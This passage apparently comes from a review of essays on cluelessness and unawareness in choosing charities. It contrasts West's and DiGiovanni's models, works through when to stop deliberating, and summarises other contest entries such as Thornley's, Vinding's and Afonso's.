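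West wants to see how well an engine plays with different settings. West agrees that the comparison becomes weaker if the rule works only with precise tuning.

### A new possibility or a new inference?

West models unawareness as logical learning that hasn't happened yet. Anthony DiGiovanni and Lukas Finnveden have collected examples that help to test this. For each one, we can ask whether the person already had some credence in the possibility or had never conceived of it.

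| What happens | New possibility? | New inference? |
|---|---|---|
| She first conceives that she might be living in a computer simulation | Yes | No |
| She sees that, on certain assumptions, an argument makes this likely | No | Yes |
| She realizes that people might run simulations to study the past, and now thinks it likelier that she is in one | Yes | Yes |
| She sees a rainbow-coloured car, which she had never pictured | Yes | No |
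| She learns Newton's laws of motion | Usually | Often |

Newton's laws are a mixed case. Few people would have thought of the exact relation between force and acceleration, but some had already imagined that an object pushed in empty space might never slow down, and merely thought it unlikely.

New possibilities don't always matter. In another example, someone forecasts whether a government will fall, based on how often governments have fallen in the past. The government then falls in the chaos after a natural disaster, a possibility she had never considered. Her forecast may still have been sound, because the past cases she used included some disasters.

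Missing a consequence of the beef campaign could involve either kind of ignorance. Someone who knew both facts about smaller animals, and had thought it unlikely that the campaign would increase the total time animals spend on farms, only needed to draw the inference. Someone who had never asked what people would eat instead of beef is more like Watson, who didn't think to ask about the dog. Both would say afterwards that they "hadn't thought of that", so past changes of mind don't clearly show which kind of ignorance people had.

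The two kinds also have to be fixed differently. *Open-minded updatelessness*, an essay about commitments that AI systems might make too early, describes a driver called Alice in a game of chicken. She is sure that her opponent will foresee that she won't swerve, and will therefore swerve himself. When he keeps going, it occurs to her that he may be a type who never swerves. She can't use the usual rule for updating on new evidence, because she had given no credence to what she has just seen. Instead, she has to choose new starting credences, as if she had thought of this type from the beginning. The essay sets logical uncertainty aside as a separate problem.

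### Does the limit cover ideas she has not had?

If V* is the verdict the commuter would eventually reach by reasoning with the concepts she has now, it doesn't account for a lawsuit, a new technology or a moral consideration that she can't yet conceive of. Like Elliott's Iggy, she couldn't discover these just by thinking longer. R may then be fairly easy to estimate, but V* is not the verdict DiGiovanni asks about, because the idealized self in the first premise can consider every possible consequence.

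She could instead let R include the changes that new concepts will bring. Steele and Stefánsson defend a principle that would allow this. If she expects only her awareness to grow, her credence in anything she can already describe should equal the average of the credences she expects to have afterwards. For example, she might give sunshine and cloud 0.4 each and "something else" 0.2. She might also expect a new idea about the weather to change her credences to 0.6 for sunshine and 0.2 for cloud, or the reverse. If she thinks these two outcomes equally likely, she expects a large change but can't predict its direction, as West requires.

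So she doesn't need to know what the new idea will be, only how it might affect her estimate. Her best guide to that is how much new ideas have changed her estimates before. The two sides disagree mainly about whether she can rely on this guide. West is willing to extrapolate from past surprises, but DiGiovanni thinks she has seen a biased sample of the considerations, and that the ones she is missing may be quite different.

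### Suspend judgment, think longer or give

Under DiGiovanni's model, the commuter should suspend judgment about which charity does more good overall. Thinking longer isn't a safe default, because research also has consequences she can't add up. She would have to decide for other reasons, such as compassion for people in need now.

On West's model, she should think until the chance of a reversal falls below some level she is willing to accept, then act on her estimate. With v = 10, a tolerance of 5% requires R to be no more than about 5.3. This leaves out how much is at stake. If she gives now and V* is negative, she loses the amount by which B was better. On average that loss is at most

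(√(v² + R) − v) / 2

because the average distance of V* from zero can't exceed √(v² + R). With v = 10 and R = 25, she loses at most 0.59 by not thinking any further. If more thought would cost her 1, she should give now, even though the chance of a reversal could be as high as 20%. With R = 100 the most she could lose is 2.07, and more thought might be worthwhile.

West says that her estimate may still be quite wrong about the world. She uses the model to decide when to stop deliberating, and treats what remains as ordinary uncertainty. Whether she can act on that uncertainty depends on whether a single set of credences represents it, and DiGiovanni's second premise is that no single set does.

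### The other entries

*Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the competition behind the August debate received 76 essays. The judges, who included DiGiovanni, put West's essay on a shortlist of seven below the three winners. They awarded none of a further prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had significantly changed their minds.

Elliott Thornley won by arguing that even very wide ranges leave some comparisons intact. Suppose there are three charities, and she could also toss a coin between A and B:

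| | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Charity A | 10 | −10 |
| Charity B | −10 | 10 |
| Charity C | −1 | −1 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 0 | 0 |

The coin toss beats C on both weightings, though neither A nor B does. So she does have an impartial reason to prefer one action to another. Thornley proposes ruling out options like C, which are not the best on any weighting, and choosing an option that is uniquely best on at least one weighting. The judge Jesse Clifton liked the argument but thought this rule gave weak support to A, which looks terrible on the other weighting.

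In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) argues against the rule that one action is better than another only if it wins on every weighting. Under this rule, if A beats B by between 1 and 30, A is better. But if a donor admits one more weighting, on which A loses by 1, she must suspend judgment completely, even though the midpoint of the range has only moved from 15.5 to 14.5. Vinding would therefore compare midpoints and let one action be better than another to some degree. Clifton doubted that anyone could specify the ends of the ranges precisely enough to use this method.

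A more basic problem affects any rule for choosing with several weightings. In *A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness*, Afonso (2026) considers two buttons, A, which cures a disease on the first weighting, and B, which cures it on the second. Since nothing else distinguishes them, the commuter should press each with probability one-half, which gives the cure a 50% chance on both weightings. Suppose she can hand the choice to someone who would press A three times in four, which would give the cure a 75% chance on the first weighting and a 25% chance on the second. If she trusts her own way of deciding, she should refuse.

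Suppose a coin toss decides whether the choice of button counts. If it doesn't, the disease is cured on the first weighting and not on the second. Her own way of deciding now gives a 75% chance of a cure on the first weighting and 25% on the second, while always pressing B would give 50% on each. To trust herself this time, she must take the pair of chances she turned down before. If only the consequences matter, she can't consistently turn the pair down in one case and take it in the other. Afonso leaves open whether some other form of self-trust would avoid the contradiction, and whether an agent can be unaware in this way.

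*A case for ignoring unawareness* (Crisford, 2026) starts from the practical thought that if the unawareness argument is right, no choice is better than another, so the commuter may as well assume the argument is wrong. Crisford grants that DiGiovanni answers this convincingly by pointing out that the commuter's other reasons might favour a different charity.

An author writing as "Impartial Partially" would let her set aside the people she is clueless about. She should then prefer a charity if it is better for someone and she has no reason to think it worse for anyone else. DiGiovanni admired the essay but doubted that such a rule would guide many real choices, since even a gift to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets, seems to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others.
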